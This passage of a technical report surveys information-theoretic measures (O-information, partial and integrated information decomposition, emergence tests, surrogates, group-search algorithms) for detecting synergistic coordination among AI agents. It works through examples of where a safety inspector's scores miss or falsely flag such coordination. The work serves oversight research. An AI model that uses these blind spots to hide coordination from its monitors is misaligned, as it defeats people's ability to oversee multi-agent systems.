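Pairwise links that share an agent, however, can produce a positive score. If B and C both copy A, the trio scores +1, even though there are only two pairwise links. Pairwise influences can also produce a negative score. Suppose each of three agents tries to choose differently from the other two, with only 0 and 1 available. They can't all succeed, which physicists call frustration. If the agents never all choose the same value and the other six outcomes are equally likely, the score is −0.17 bits, even though no rule acts on all three agents at once.

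Because O-information is additive, redundancy can cancel synergy, whether they occur in different parts of a group or among the same agents. Suppose three agents each report two bits. Their first bits are copies of one coin, and their second bits form an independent parity trio. Each agent has an entropy of 2 bits and the group has a joint entropy of 3 bits, so TC is 6 − 3 = 3 bits. No agent has a private part, so DTC is also 3 bits. O-information is therefore zero, although the group contains a full copying trio and a full parity trio. S-information is still 6 bits, which shows that the agents are not independent.

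James and Crutchfield (2016), in *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, compared this system with one that has only pairwise dependence. The second system has three random bits, and each pair of agents shares a different one. Every agent again has 2 bits of entropy, every pair has 3, and the whole group has 3. All the entropies match, so the two systems can't be distinguished by any measure that only adds and subtracts entropies, including TC, DTC, O-information and S-information.

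Partial information decomposition can distinguish the two systems with a suitable redundancy function. In both systems, A and B jointly carry 2 bits about C. James and Crutchfield found that with BROJA, one bit is redundant and one synergistic in the first system, while both are unique in the second. I_min assigns one redundant and one synergistic bit to both systems, as it does with the two-bit copy.

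A score near zero therefore has at least two explanations. Caprioglio and Berthouze (2026), in *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies*, distinguish them for trios by splitting the score into two averages:

$$\Omega = \overline{I(X_i;X_j)} - \overline{I(X_i;X_j|X_k)}.$$

The first is the average mutual information in a pair, and the second is the same average given the remaining agent. The agents are close to independent if both are near zero, whereas strong effects are cancelling if both are large. Both averages are 1 bit in each of James and Crutchfield's two systems, so the split rules out independence but doesn't distinguish the two systems.

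A safety inspector could easily miss a synergistic group if redundancy elsewhere cancels out its score. Suppose a team of eight agents contains one parity trio and five agents that copy one another. The trio scores −1 and the copiers score +3, so the team scores +2. An inspector who scored only the whole team would correctly conclude that redundancy dominates, but might wrongly infer that no agents were combining information.

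### Reading the sign and the size

If three agents have a negative score, its absolute value is the lower limit on synergy from the previous section. The earlier approval example, in which software goes live only if two agents approve it, scores −0.19 bits, so it has at least 0.19 bits of synergy.

The size of the score is harder to interpret in larger groups, as the cases below show. All values except those in the last column are in bits.

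| Group | TC | DTC | O-information | S-information | O ÷ S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 2 | 1 | +1 | 3 | +0.33 |
| Three-agent parity | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Three agents with a copied bit and a parity bit each | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Ten copies | 9 | 1 | +8 | 10 | +0.80 |
| Ten-agent parity | 1 | 9 | −8 | 10 | −0.80 |
| Eight separate parity trios | 8 | 16 | −8 | 24 | −0.33 |

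A ten-agent parity group and eight parity trios both score −8. Varley, Mediano and colleagues (2025), in *The topology of synergy*, note that most analyses use only the sign because the size is difficult to compare between systems. They suggest dividing O-information by S-information, as shown in the last column. The eight trios then get the same value as a single trio, and the ten-agent group gets a lower one.

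Another way of writing the score explains why size mixes the amount of synergy with the number of agents involved. Varley, Pope and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex*, expressed it through what happens to TC when one agent is missing:

$$\Omega = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TC}(X_{-i}) - (n-2)\,\text{TC}(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

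A team of $n$ agents might contain a parity group of $k$, with everyone else tossing an independent coin. Removing any of the $n-k$ outsiders leaves the group's 1 bit of TC intact, and removing any member destroys it. The score is $(n-k)-(n-2) = 2-k$, whatever the size of the team. If a separate pair shared a bit, that bit would survive $n-2$ of the removals, so the pair would score zero. In effect, O-information is negative when removing single agents destroys more of the dependence than it would if the dependence came from such pairs.

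Varley (2026), in *The many faces of multivariate information*, replaces the 2 in this formula with an adjustable number $k$ and reverses the sign:

$$\Delta^k = (n-k)\,\text{TC}(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{TC}(X_{-i}).$$

S-information, DTC and negative O-information are the cases $k=0$, $k=1$ and $k=2$. Setting $k=3$ compares the group with parity trios instead of pairs, so the eight trios score 0 and the ten-agent parity group scores 7. This helps with pure cases, but copying still lowers the value, so synergy and redundancy can cancel.

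A negative score also gives little information about individual pairs unless it is close to its minimum. For five agents with one bit each, Rosas and colleagues' bounds restrict a pair's mutual information only when the score is below −2. A parity trio plus two separate agents that copy each other scores −1, even though the copying pair shares a full bit.

The sign also does not identify which members are responsible. In their study of Baroque music, Rosas and colleagues found a positive score for Arcangelo Corelli's works in four parts (two violins, viola and cello). Many of the original scores had only three parts, and the viola and cello both played the bass line, which explains most of the redundancy. A related score for each pair of instruments was positive for every pair except the two violins, whose relationship was slightly synergistic, a difference that the single score for the quartet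 does not show.

### Why this balance is a natural one

*Characterising high-order interdependence via entropic conjugation* (Rosas, Gutknecht and colleagues, 2024) offers a justification for using TC minus DTC rather than one of the many other combinations of entropies. It starts from the average mutual information between two agents when the outputs of a given number of others are already known. Any measure that adds and subtracts entropies, treats all agents alike and is zero for independent agents is a weighted sum of these averages. For five agents, the weights are as follows.

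| Other agents the observer knows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DTC | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| S-information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| O-information | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

TC gives the most weight to dependence between two agents that is visible without knowing any of the others, and DTC gives it the least. Entropic conjugation reverses the order of the averages by replacing the mutual information between two agents given some of the others with their mutual information given the remaining others. It swaps TC and DTC, leaves S-information unchanged, and reverses the sign of O-information.

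Conjugation also exchanges redundant and synergistic atoms in partial information decomposition, whatever the redundancy function. For example, the atom "1 or 2" becomes "{1,2}". A measure that changes sign under conjugation therefore gives redundancy and synergy equal and opposite weight, which neither TC nor DTC does alone.

For three or four agents, O-information is the only measure with this property, apart from multiples of it. For five or more agents, other measures have it too, including interaction information when the number of agents is odd. Among these, only O-information requires a number of entropies that grows in proportion to the size of the group, so its special status in large groups depends partly on how few entropies it needs.

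The paper also tests whether the balance matters in practice, using simulated systems of eight small magnets that each point up or down. In ten systems the magnets tended to align, in ten they tended to oppose one another, and in ten they interacted weakly. The researchers calculated all seven averages for each system and looked for the combinations that best captured how the systems differed. Two combinations, one resembling S-information and the other O-information, explained almost all the variation. This suggests that strength and balance are the right two numbers to report together, at least for small systems of this kind.

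### The contribution of each member

The gradient of O-information is the change in the score when one agent joins the group, or equally what the group loses when that agent leaves:

$$\partial_i\Omega = \Omega(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \Omega(X_{-i}).$$

The gradient is negative when the agent adds mainly synergy and positive when it adds mainly redundancy. Scagliarini, Nuzzi and colleagues introduced the measure in *Gradients of O-information* (2022) and proved that its limits are asymmetric. For agents with one bit each, a new member can raise the score by at most 1 but can lower it by as much as $n-2$. Nine independent coins score 0, and adding a tenth agent that outputs their parity lowers the score to −8. Adding a tenth copy to nine identical ones raises the score only from 7 to 8.

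One test of gradients used seven simulated magnets, six in a ring and one in the centre. The six outer magnets could satisfy all their interactions at once until the central magnet was added, which introduced frustration. The central magnet had a negative gradient and the outer ones had positive gradients, so the measure correctly identified the source of the frustration.

They also analysed 14 quarterly series on the US economy from 1959 to 2020. Seven had significantly positive gradients, the largest being employee compensation at 0.59. Only private domestic investment had a significantly negative gradient, at −0.26. They also computed a second-order gradient, which measures how much one variable's presence changes another's contribution. Here, by contrast, most of the significant pairs were synergistic. Gross domestic product took part in more of them than any other series, although its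 own gradient was not significant.

Gradients can mislead when one member of a group copies another. If a fourth agent D, which copies A, joins the parity trio A, B and C, the total score rises from −1 to 0. A and D each have a gradient of +1, while B and C have gradients of 0. No agent has a negative gradient, yet A, B and C still form a parity trio. In any trio, all three gradients equal the trio's score, because the pair left after removing one agent always scores zero. A gradient therefore describes an agent's role in one group, and a researcher still needs to score smaller groups to locate the synergy.

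### Scores for single moments

An average over a long record can also hide differences between one moment and another. Scagliarini, Marinazzo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies on individual patterns via the local O-information*, give every joint state its own score. They replace each entropy in the formula with the surprise of what actually happened, $h(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$:

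$$\omega(x) = (n-2)\,h(x_1,\dots,x_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i)-h(x_{-i})\right].$$

Averaging these local scores over all states, weighted by their probabilities, gives the ordinary O-information. The approval example has four equally likely states.

| Agent A | Agent B | Software | Local score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Stays offline | +0.42 |
| Refuses | Approves | Stays offline | −0.58 |
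| Approves | Refuses | Stays offline | −0.58 |
| Approves | Approves | Goes live | 0 |

When both agents refuse, the state is redundant because either refusal is enough to predict the outcome. When they disagree, the state is synergistic because someone who sees only the approval and the outcome has to combine the two to infer that the other agent refused. The average over all four states is −0.19 bits, which doesn't match the value for any one of them.

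Scagliarini and colleagues applied the local score to about 40,000 four-note chords from 172 of Bach's chorales. Ordinary O-information is negative for this music, but individual chords ranged from strongly redundant to strongly synergistic. The most redundant state was silence in all four voices. Synergistic chords tended to contain more dissonant intervals and more sharps, and common chords were slightly more redundant on average. Only 1,715 of the 28,561 possible combinations occurred. The score of a chord that Bach used once or twice depends on a very uncertain probability, so the highest and lowest scores are the least reliable.

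In a log of AI agents' outputs, local scores could pick out the rounds in which those outputs were most synergistic. But the overall and local scores depend only on how often each joint state occurs, so shuffling the rounds would leave them all unchanged. Testing whether the agents' joint state in one round carries information about the next therefore requires a time-lagged measure.

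## Measuring synergy in what happens next

Suppose agents A and B each pick a random bit every round, and C outputs the parity of their bits from the previous round. The three outputs from any one round are independent, so ordinary O-information is zero. The dependence appears only when a researcher compares consecutive rounds.

Two kinds of measure make this comparison. Dynamical O-information measures how a set of agents jointly affects the prediction of one agent's next state. Tests for emergence check whether the group as a whole predicts its own future in a way that its members do not when taken separately.

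### Dynamical O-information

Stramaglia, Scagliarini and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information*, start from the change in O-information when one variable joins a group, which is the gradient described earlier. Here the group consists of the current states of $n$ source agents, and the variable that joins is the next state of a target agent Z. Every term is conditional on Z's current state, or on several past states if Z has a longer memory:

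$$d\Omega = (1-n)\,I(Z_{t+1};X_t\,|\,Z_t) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} I(Z_{t+1};X_{-j,t}\,|\,Z_t).$$

$X_t$ stands for all the sources and $X_{-j,t}$ for all of them except source $j$. A negative score again means that synergy dominates. In the example above, A and B together give 1 bit of information about C's next output, and neither gives any alone, so the score is −1. If C used the parity of $n$ agents, the score would be $1-n$.

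Conditioning on Z's past prevents the common mistake of treating copies of Z's bit as influences on Z. Suppose Z rarely changes its bit, and A and B copy it within the same round. Both copies predict Z's next bit, so without conditioning the score would be close to +1, as if A and B were sending Z redundant instructions. With conditioning, the score is zero because A and B add nothing to the prediction that Z's own last bit already gives. Conditioning also removes the effect of an outside signal that all the agents follow, to the extent that Z's past reflects that signal.

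The score is always zero for a single source, so the measure cannot detect influence that runs only from one agent to another. Stramaglia and colleagues constructed an example with three random bits and a fourth bit that depends on them one step later. In one setting, the fourth bit follows a parity rule on all three sources 70% of the time. Their probabilities give a score of −0.24 bits for the three sources together and zero for every pair. In another setting, the fourth bit also depends on the parity of the first two sources. That pair scores −0.28 bits and all three sources together score −0.75 bits, because the score of a larger set includes the contributions of the smaller sets inside it.

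They also applied the measure to 169 recording channels in the brain of a monkey judging which way dots moved on a screen. An earlier study had found that some neurons carried no information about the monkey's decision. Individually, these neurons also contributed almost nothing to predicting the neurons that carried that information, but they became the most important members of the synergistic sets as the sets grew.

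Robiglio, Neri and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems*, avoid choosing a target by giving every member a turn and adding up the scores:

$$d\Omega^{\text{tot}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} d\Omega(X_j;\,X_{-j}).$$

This total dynamical O-information is −1 for A, B and C, all of it from C's turn as the target.

### Three tests for emergence

The emergence tests come from *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020). Its theory concerns a macro signal $V$, a single variable computed from all the agents' states, such as the number of agents that output 1. An observer who knows every agent's state learns nothing more from $V$, but $V$ may predict something that no single agent's state predicts.

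For example, suppose a group of agents choose their bits at random each round, except that 90% of the time the parity of the whole group stays the same as in the round before. Even the complete record of the group doesn't help predict any one agent's next bit, but the current parity provides 0.53 bits of information about the next parity.

The **unique information criterion** turns this into a definition. A macro signal is causally emergent if it has unique information about the group's next state, compared with each agent taken separately:

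$$\text{Un}(V_t;\,X_{t+1}\,|\,X_t) > 0.$$

With observational data, "causally" refers only to prediction. Checking the criterion directly requires the full statistics of the group's states, which few records are long enough to provide.

**Emergence capacity** removes the need to propose a macro signal. Rosas and colleagues proved that a group has an emergent macro signal if and only if its members carry synergistic information about their joint next state. The amount of this synergy is also an upper limit on the unique information of any macro signal. Riedl and Rosas describe a simpler version for real data. They measure the synergy each pair of agents has about its own joint next state, then report the median over all pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the median could be zero even if 22 pairs were synergistic.

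The **practical criterion** takes the macro signal's prediction of itself and subtracts each agent's prediction of it:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} I(X_{j,t};V_{t+1}).$$

Each term relates the next value of the macro signal to the current value of either one agent or the macro signal itself, so the score remains computable for large groups. A positive value is sufficient for emergence but not necessary, so a negative value is inconclusive.

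In one test, Rosas and colleagues simulated the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and set small moving patterns on course to collide. They used the types of pattern present as the macro signal. This signal carried 0.99 bits about the types left after the collision, and the practical score was still 0.58 after subtracting the predictions of all 225 cells.

The practical measures are independent of the choice of redundancy function only within limits, though *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of this research, describes them as independent of it. The proof assumes that agents have at least as much synergy about a target as about anything computed from that target. Minimum mutual information (MMI) has this property, but BROJA does not. As an earlier example showed, BROJA assigns two coins 1 bit of synergy about their parity and none about the pair of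 results, which determines the parity. Researchers who prefer BROJA therefore can't rely on the proof.

### From four parts to sixteen

Ordinary partial information decomposition shows where information about the future comes from, but treats the future as a single target. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID), the framework behind the emergence tests, also shows how that information is distributed across the agents' futures. For two agents, it classifies information in the past as redundant, unique to one agent, unique to the other, or synergistic, and does the same for the future. Pairing each past category with each future category gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms.

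In *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with three systems of two agents each. Each system follows a given rule, and all choices are otherwise random.

| Rule | Where the information starts | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 repeats agent 1's last bit | Unique to agent 1 | Unique to agent 2 |
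| Agent 1 outputs the parity of both last bits | Synergistic | Unique to agent 1 |
| The parity of the two bits stays the same | Synergistic | Synergistic |

In all three systems, the pair's current state gives 1 bit of information about its next state, and neither agent's past predicts its own future. An older measure subtracts what the agents individually predict about their own futures from what the pair predicts about its next state, so it gives all three systems 1 bit. Emergence capacity is the sum of the four atoms that start as synergy, so it is zero for the first system and 1 bit for the other two. Rosas and colleagues call synergy that ends up in individual agents downward causation, and synergy that stays synergistic causal decoupling.

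ΦID also affects how researchers should interpret transfer entropy, the information that one agent's past adds about another's next state when the other's own past is known. Mediano and colleagues show that it combines four atoms, only one of which is a plain transfer from one agent to the other. In recordings of 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*, transfer entropy was higher from breathing to heart rate than from heart rate to breathing. Most of the difference came from synergy between the past of the heart and the past of the breath, and the plain transfer atom did not differ significantly. Dynamical O-information misses this kind of synergy if there is only one source. For example, if agent B's next bit is the parity of its own last bit and agent A's, the score is zero, because conditioning on B's past makes A look like an ordinary single influence.

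The framework still requires a researcher to choose a redundancy function, because it provides only 15 equations for 16 atoms. Mediano and colleagues use a version of MMI. In *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) try to replace the choice of function with a geometric definition. They measure synergy as the distance between the real system and the closest combination of models in which a single source explains the target.

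### Copying agents score too low

The practical criterion can err in both directions. The two worked examples below, copying agents and independent agents, are this report's own calculations from the definitions, not published results.

Suppose ten agents always output the same bit, and the bit changes in one round out of ten. If the macro signal is the agents' sum, it carries 0.53 bits about its next value, and each agent carries the same 0.53 bits. The practical score is therefore 0.53 − 10 × 0.53 = −4.8 bits, because the formula subtracts the same information ten times.

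These agents have no synergy, so the negative score is not a problem by itself. It becomes one when a group has both redundancy and synergy. Suppose each of the ten agents also has a second, random bit, and the parity of these second bits persists 90% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the macro signal records both the common bit and the parity, it carries 1.06 bits about its next value. The ten agents' predictions still add up to 5.31 bits, so the score is −4.2 and fails to detect the persistent parity.

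Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding back what the formula subtracts too often. Information that all $n$ agents share enters the sum $n$ times, so their first correction restores $n-1$ of those copies:

$$\Psi_1 = \Psi + (n-1)\,R(X_{1,t},\dots,X_{n,t};\,V_{t+1}).$$

Here $R$ is the information about the next macro signal that is redundant across all agents. Further corrections account for information shared by all but one agent, all but two, and so on. With MMI as the redundancy function, the first correction raises the score of the ten copying agents to exactly zero. In the mixed group, it recovers the 0.53 bits of the persistent parity.

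Sas and colleagues tested the method on simulated flocks of ten birds, with the flock's centre of mass as the macro signal. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled in a rigid formation and the original score averaged −1.39. The first correction raised it to 0.66. For a looser flock, the score rose only from 0.63 to 0.78. They then analysed six recordings of ten fish swimming in a shallow tank. The average score rose from −0.01 to 0.98 after correction, and they interpret this as detecting the schooling visible in the video.

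A drawback of the correction is that the result now depends on a redundancy function. If the agents are alike and the function is MMI, the corrected score is how well the macro signal predicts its own future minus how well one agent predicts that future. A group can easily get a positive score, even if its agents have nothing to do with one another.

### Independent agents score too high

Suppose each agent chooses its first bit by a coin toss and then repeats its last bit, switching only rarely and independently of the others. Let the macro signal be the sum of the bits. The values below are the limits as switches become very rare, assuming the record is long enough to contain many switches.

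| Bits | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| The sum's information about its next value | 1.50 | 2.71 |
| One agent's information about the next sum | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| The same, added over all agents | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Practical score | +0.50 | +1.94 |
| Practical score after the first correction, with MMI | +1.00 | +2.63 |

For two agents, the sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The next sum is almost always the same, so the current sum predicts nearly all 1.5 bits. Knowing only A's bit leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about B's, so A provides about 0.5 bits, and so does B. The remaining half bit is synergy, but it arises because the researcher added the two bits, not because of anything the agents do together.

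The score grows with the number of agents, and the correction makes this worse. MMI counts the agents' equal amounts of information as shared information, even though each agent carries a different bit. Less persistent agents get lower scores, but two agents that repeat themselves 90% of the time still score +0.16.

Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found the same effect in particles that move at random along a line, using their centre of mass as the macro signal. With no forces between the particles, the practical score was positive, and in very large groups the centre of mass met the theory's condition for causal decoupling. Connecting neighbouring particles with weak springs lowered the score. The researchers suggest calling the centre of mass "statistically autonomous" because its present position predicts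 its future better than any single particle's position does.

That defence is fair, because the theory defines emergence by prediction and was never presented as a way to detect interaction. But the result is still a false positive for someone trying to find out whether AI agents are working together.

Emergence capacity gives the same false alarm when it is computed with I_min or MMI. The joint next state of two such agents is the two-bit copy discussed earlier, to which BROJA assigns no synergy but these two functions assign 1 bit. With either one, every pair in the group gets 1 bit, so the median is 1 bit whatever the group's size. Liardi and colleagues likewise found that MMI splits the predictive information of two independent particles equally between redundancy and synergy.

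Dynamical O-information avoids the problem because each agent's own past already accounts for its next bit. But it has other gaps, as the following calculations for groups of three show. Persistence is again almost perfect, the macro signal is the sum, and all values are in bits. Synergy is negative in the first column of scores and positive in the other two.

| Three agents | Total dynamical O-information | Median pairwise emergence capacity (MMI) | Practical score |
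|---|---|---|---|
| One outputs the parity of the other two's last bits | −1 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Random bits whose overall parity persists | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Copies of one persistent bit | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Independent agents that repeat themselves | 0 | +1 | +0.88 |

Pairwise emergence capacity misses both groups that follow a parity rule and is positive only for the agents that ignore one another. In the first row, A and B determine C's next bit, but the test considers only the next states of A and B. In the second row, dynamical O-information has no usable target because no individual agent is predictable.

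### Surrogates that keep each agent's habits

A raw score above zero is therefore weak evidence of coordination. Researchers usually compare it with scores from surrogate data, which has been shuffled or shifted to destroy one kind of structure. The comparison works only if the surrogates keep everything that could produce the score even if the agents were independent. *Nonlinear multivariate analysis of Neurophysiological Signals* states that, for pairs of brain signals, surrogates should preserve all the structure of each signal and destroy only the dependence between them.

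Shuffling each agent's rounds fails this requirement because it removes the agent's tendency to repeat itself. The surrogate scores then fall to about zero, so the independent agents' entire score looks like a real effect.

Shuffling whole rounds, with all the agents kept together, fails for the same reason. Shuffling blocks of two rounds helps only partly, because half of the round-to-round steps still join unrelated rounds. For two independent agents that almost always repeat themselves, emergence capacity under MMI is 1 bit in the real data and, by this reference's calculation, about 0.26 bits in such surrogates. The 0.74-bit difference would look like synergy even though the agents never interact. Riedl describes both joint blocks and separate time shifts in tests on language models, so how to interpret a given result depends on which method was used.

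Separate time shifts do meet the requirement. The researcher shifts each agent's record by a different random number of rounds, wrapping the rounds that run off the end back to the beginning. Each agent keeps its own sequence of choices, apart from one artificial join, but the agents no longer line up. Independent agents get about the same score after the shift as before, which shows that their original score was a false alarm. A group whose parity persists loses its score, because the parity of misaligned records is random. The ten copying agents, which change their bit in one round out of ten, become ten independent agents, so their surrogates score about +0.3, while the real data score −4.8.

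Shifting needs long records, however. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares surrogate methods for brain responses to natural stimuli such as speech, and finds that small shifts of a slowly changing signal leave it almost as well aligned as before. Short recordings therefore offer too few independent shifts for a usable test. The same problem arises with agents that typically hold a choice for ten rounds, because a record of 30 rounds contains only about three clearly different alignments.

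For such short records, a researcher could instead estimate how often each agent switches and simulate independent agents with those rates. This provides as many surrogates as needed, but any habit the simulation leaves out, such as a tendency to switch after every failure, could again be mistaken for synergy.

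## Searching for groups that overlap

The measures described so far score a group that somebody has already chosen. An inspector of a team of AI agents usually has no group in mind, so they must score many candidates and then decide which to report. The number of candidates makes this difficult, though faster software has helped. A harder problem is that one real group makes many other sets look synergistic, and most of those sets overlap with it.

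### From scores to a list

The number of possible groups grows quickly with the size of the team.

| Agents in the team | Triples | Sets of four | Sets of five | Sets of ten | All sets of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 1 | 968 |
| 30 | 4,060 | 27,405 | 142,506 | 30,045,015 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 100 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 | 75,287,520 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A team of 100 has room for at most 33 triples with no shared members, so any longer list of triples must contain overlaps.

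Researchers commonly select groups by testing each one's score and keeping those that pass. *Multiplex Hypergraph Modeling of Higher Order Structures in Psychometric Networks* (2026) does this for sets of three to five variables. Shuffling each variable separately gives the range of O-information that arises without any dependence. A set's O-information must fall outside that range after correction for the number of tests and have an absolute value of at least 0.15. The researchers then resample the data and drop any set whose confidence interval includes zero. Each remaining set becomes a hyperedge, a link that can join more than two variables, and together the hyperedges form a hypergraph.

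These tests can show that a set's score is not zero, but not that the set has the right members. Suppose three agents in a team of 100 form a parity trio and the other 97 toss coins. Adding a coin-tosser to the trio leaves its O-information unchanged, so every set that contains the trio scores −1. There are $2^{97}$ such sets, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹, and only one of them is the trio itself.

The definition in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) has the same consequence. It uses effective information, the mutual information between causes and effects when an experimenter sets the causes at random. A synergistic hyperedge exists whenever several sources together have more effective information about a target than the sum of their separate amounts. A source with no influence changes neither quantity, so adding it to a synergistic group produces another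 hyperedge of equal weight.

### Five agents and two overlapping rules

In a small constructed example, two real groups share a member. Agents A, B, C, D and E each output one bit per round. The outputs of A, B and C must contain an even number of ones, and so must the outputs of C, D and E. The agents otherwise choose at random, which leaves eight equally likely joint outcomes.

This is the earlier five-agent example with different letters. As before, the two rules create an unplanned parity group, here A, B, D and E.

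The entropy formula gives the O-information of every set. In the whole team, each agent has 1 bit of entropy, all five together have 3 bits, and any four also have 3 bits. The team's O-information is therefore 3 × 3 + 5 × (1 − 3) = −1.

| Set | O-information (bits) | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | −1 | A designed group |
| CDE | −1 | A designed group |
| ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, ADE, BCD, BCE, BDE | 0 | Three independent bits |
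| ABDE | −2 | The unplanned parity group |
| ABCD, ABCE | −1 | ABC and an outsider |
| ACDE, BCDE | −1 | CDE and an outsider |
| ABCDE | −1 | The whole team |

Eight of the 16 sets have negative scores, although the designer created only two groups. ABDE has the lowest score, but it is a by-product, and its four members may never have exchanged a message. It scores lower than the designed groups only because larger parity groups always do. Dividing by S-information, which some researchers suggest for comparing groups of different sizes, still leaves ABDE lower, at −0.50 compared with −0.33 for the designed groups.

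The four sets that consist of a designed group and an outsider all score −1, the same as the designed groups. D's bit is independent of the bits of A, B and C taken together, but the score of ABCD does not show this.

The third difficulty is the most serious, because no better measure can remove it. Any two of the three parity rules imply the remaining one. A designer who imposed rules on ABC and ABDE, or on CDE and ABDE, would get the same eight outcomes with the same probabilities. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the agents' outputs which two rules the designer chose, however long the record is, and would need other evidence, such as a log of who sent messages to whom.

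### What the search algorithms find

Belloli, Mediano and colleagues (2025), in *THOI*, present a software library that makes exhaustive search, which scores every set, practical for about 30 variables. The program converts each variable to a Gaussian distribution while keeping its values in the same order, then computes the correlations between all pairs once. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, the entropy of any set can be calculated from the correlations among its members, so the program can process sets in large batches. On a laptop, it scored every set of three or more drawn from 30 variables in 5.8 hours. The researchers estimate that three older programs would need 2 days, 221 days and 17 years. Each extra variable doubles the number of sets, so 40 variables would take this program at least eight months.

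The shortcut also limits what the program can detect. In the five-agent team every pair has a correlation of zero, so the Gaussian method gives all 16 sets a score of about zero. It can detect synergy when some pairs are correlated. For example, if one signal is the sum of two independent signals plus noise and has a correlation of 0.5 with each, the trio scores −0.08 bits. Belloli and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss dependence in non-Gaussian data. For agents whose outputs are discrete choices, this is a strong reason to count joint states directly, even though counting needs far more data.

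For larger teams, the search has to skip most sets. Greedy growth scores every set of the smallest size, keeps the best one or the best few, and then adds whichever member gives the lowest score. If it keeps one set at each size, growing from a triple to ten members in a team of 100 requires scoring only 658 more sets.

This suits redundancy, which builds up one copy at a time, but synergy can appear all at once, as Scagliarini and colleagues showed by proving limits for gradients. If four of the 100 agents form a parity group and the rest toss coins, every triple scores zero. A search that starts from a random triple has a 1 in 40,425 chance of starting inside the group.

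Belloli and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in a test on 100 simulated variables, divided into five independent systems of 20: two redundant, two synergistic and one with no dependence. Greedy growth found the most redundant sets after 20 repeats but needed about a hundred times as many to find the most synergistic ones. The synergy in the synergistic systems depends on one variable that combines the others, so any set without that variable has none.

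Greedy growth also needs a rule for when to stop. Stramaglia and colleagues, who use dynamical O-information, accept a new source only if it improves the score by more than time-shifted copies of the same source do. In principle, this keeps out irrelevant sources. For one neuron in their monkey recordings, they compared each addition with 30,000 shifted copies, and the synergistic group stopped growing at five sources.

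Simulated annealing starts with a random set and repeatedly swaps some of its members. It always accepts a swap that lowers the score. It accepts a swap that raises the score by $\Delta\Omega$ with probability

$$p = e^{-\Delta\Omega/T},$$

where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the search. A swap that raises the score by 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance when $T$ is 1 and a 0.7% chance when $T$ is 0.1. The search can therefore escape from a mediocre set early on and settles down later. In the 100-variable test, annealing found the synergistic systems with far fewer repeats than greedy growth. It has no advantage with the hidden parity group of four, though, because a set with three of the right members scores no better than a set with none.

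Hourican, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Search Algorithms for Identifying Synergistic Associations in High-Dimensional Datasets*, use pairwise statistics to guide annealing towards sets whose members share little mutual information and so are less likely to be redundant. They also try particle swarm optimization, in which many searches run at once and each moves towards the best set any of them has found. One of their data sets has 1,426 blood measurements, which form about 482 million triples. Pairwise statistics can help a search avoid redundancy, but they cannot distinguish a parity trio from three independent coins.

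Another approach is to start with the whole team and repeatedly remove the agent with the highest gradient, which is the one whose removal lowers the score most or raises it least. Pruning 100 agents down to three means computing only about 5,000 scores, although the early ones require the joint entropy of nearly all the agents.

In the five-agent team, these methods give different results. Greedy growth starts from ABC or CDE and never reaches ABDE, because every triple inside ABDE scores zero. Annealing that can change the size of the set tends toward ABDE, which has the lowest score. Pruning also ends at ABDE. It removes C first, because C has a gradient of +1 in the full team and the other agents have gradients of 0. Removing C destroys both designed groups, since it is the only agent that belongs to both.

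### Deciding who belongs

Researchers have proposed several rules for rejecting sets with unnecessary members. Varley and colleagues remove each member in turn and recalculate the score, but their paper states the rule in two ways that differ when a removal leaves the score unchanged. In the results section, every removal must raise the score, whereas in the methods section, no removal may lower it. Only the stricter version rejects their example of three synergistic elements and two independent ones. Exact ties are rare in real data, where sampling noise will push the score slightly up or down when an irrelevant member is removed, so a practical version of the rule needs a minimum change.

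Even the strict version accepts two unrelated groups as one. If ABC is combined with a separate parity trio, the combined set scores −2, and removing any of its six members raises the score to −1. The same thing happened in the 100-variable test, where the lowest-scoring set had 40 variables and combined the two independent synergistic systems. The search had worked correctly, because scores add up over independent groups.

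Second-order gradients can separate groups that don't overlap. In the set of six, two members of the same trio have a second-order gradient of −1, and two members of different trios have a gradient of 0. The method fails when groups overlap. In the five-agent team, A and B have a gradient of 0, as if they were unrelated, while A and C have a gradient of +2, which would normally indicate redundancy.

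A stricter rule rejects any set that contains a smaller synergistic set. It separates the two trios and removes outsiders, but it can also discard real groups. In Stramaglia and colleagues' four-bit example, one bit depends on the parity of two sources and also on the parity of three. The rule would keep the smaller group and reject the larger one, although both parities affect the bit.

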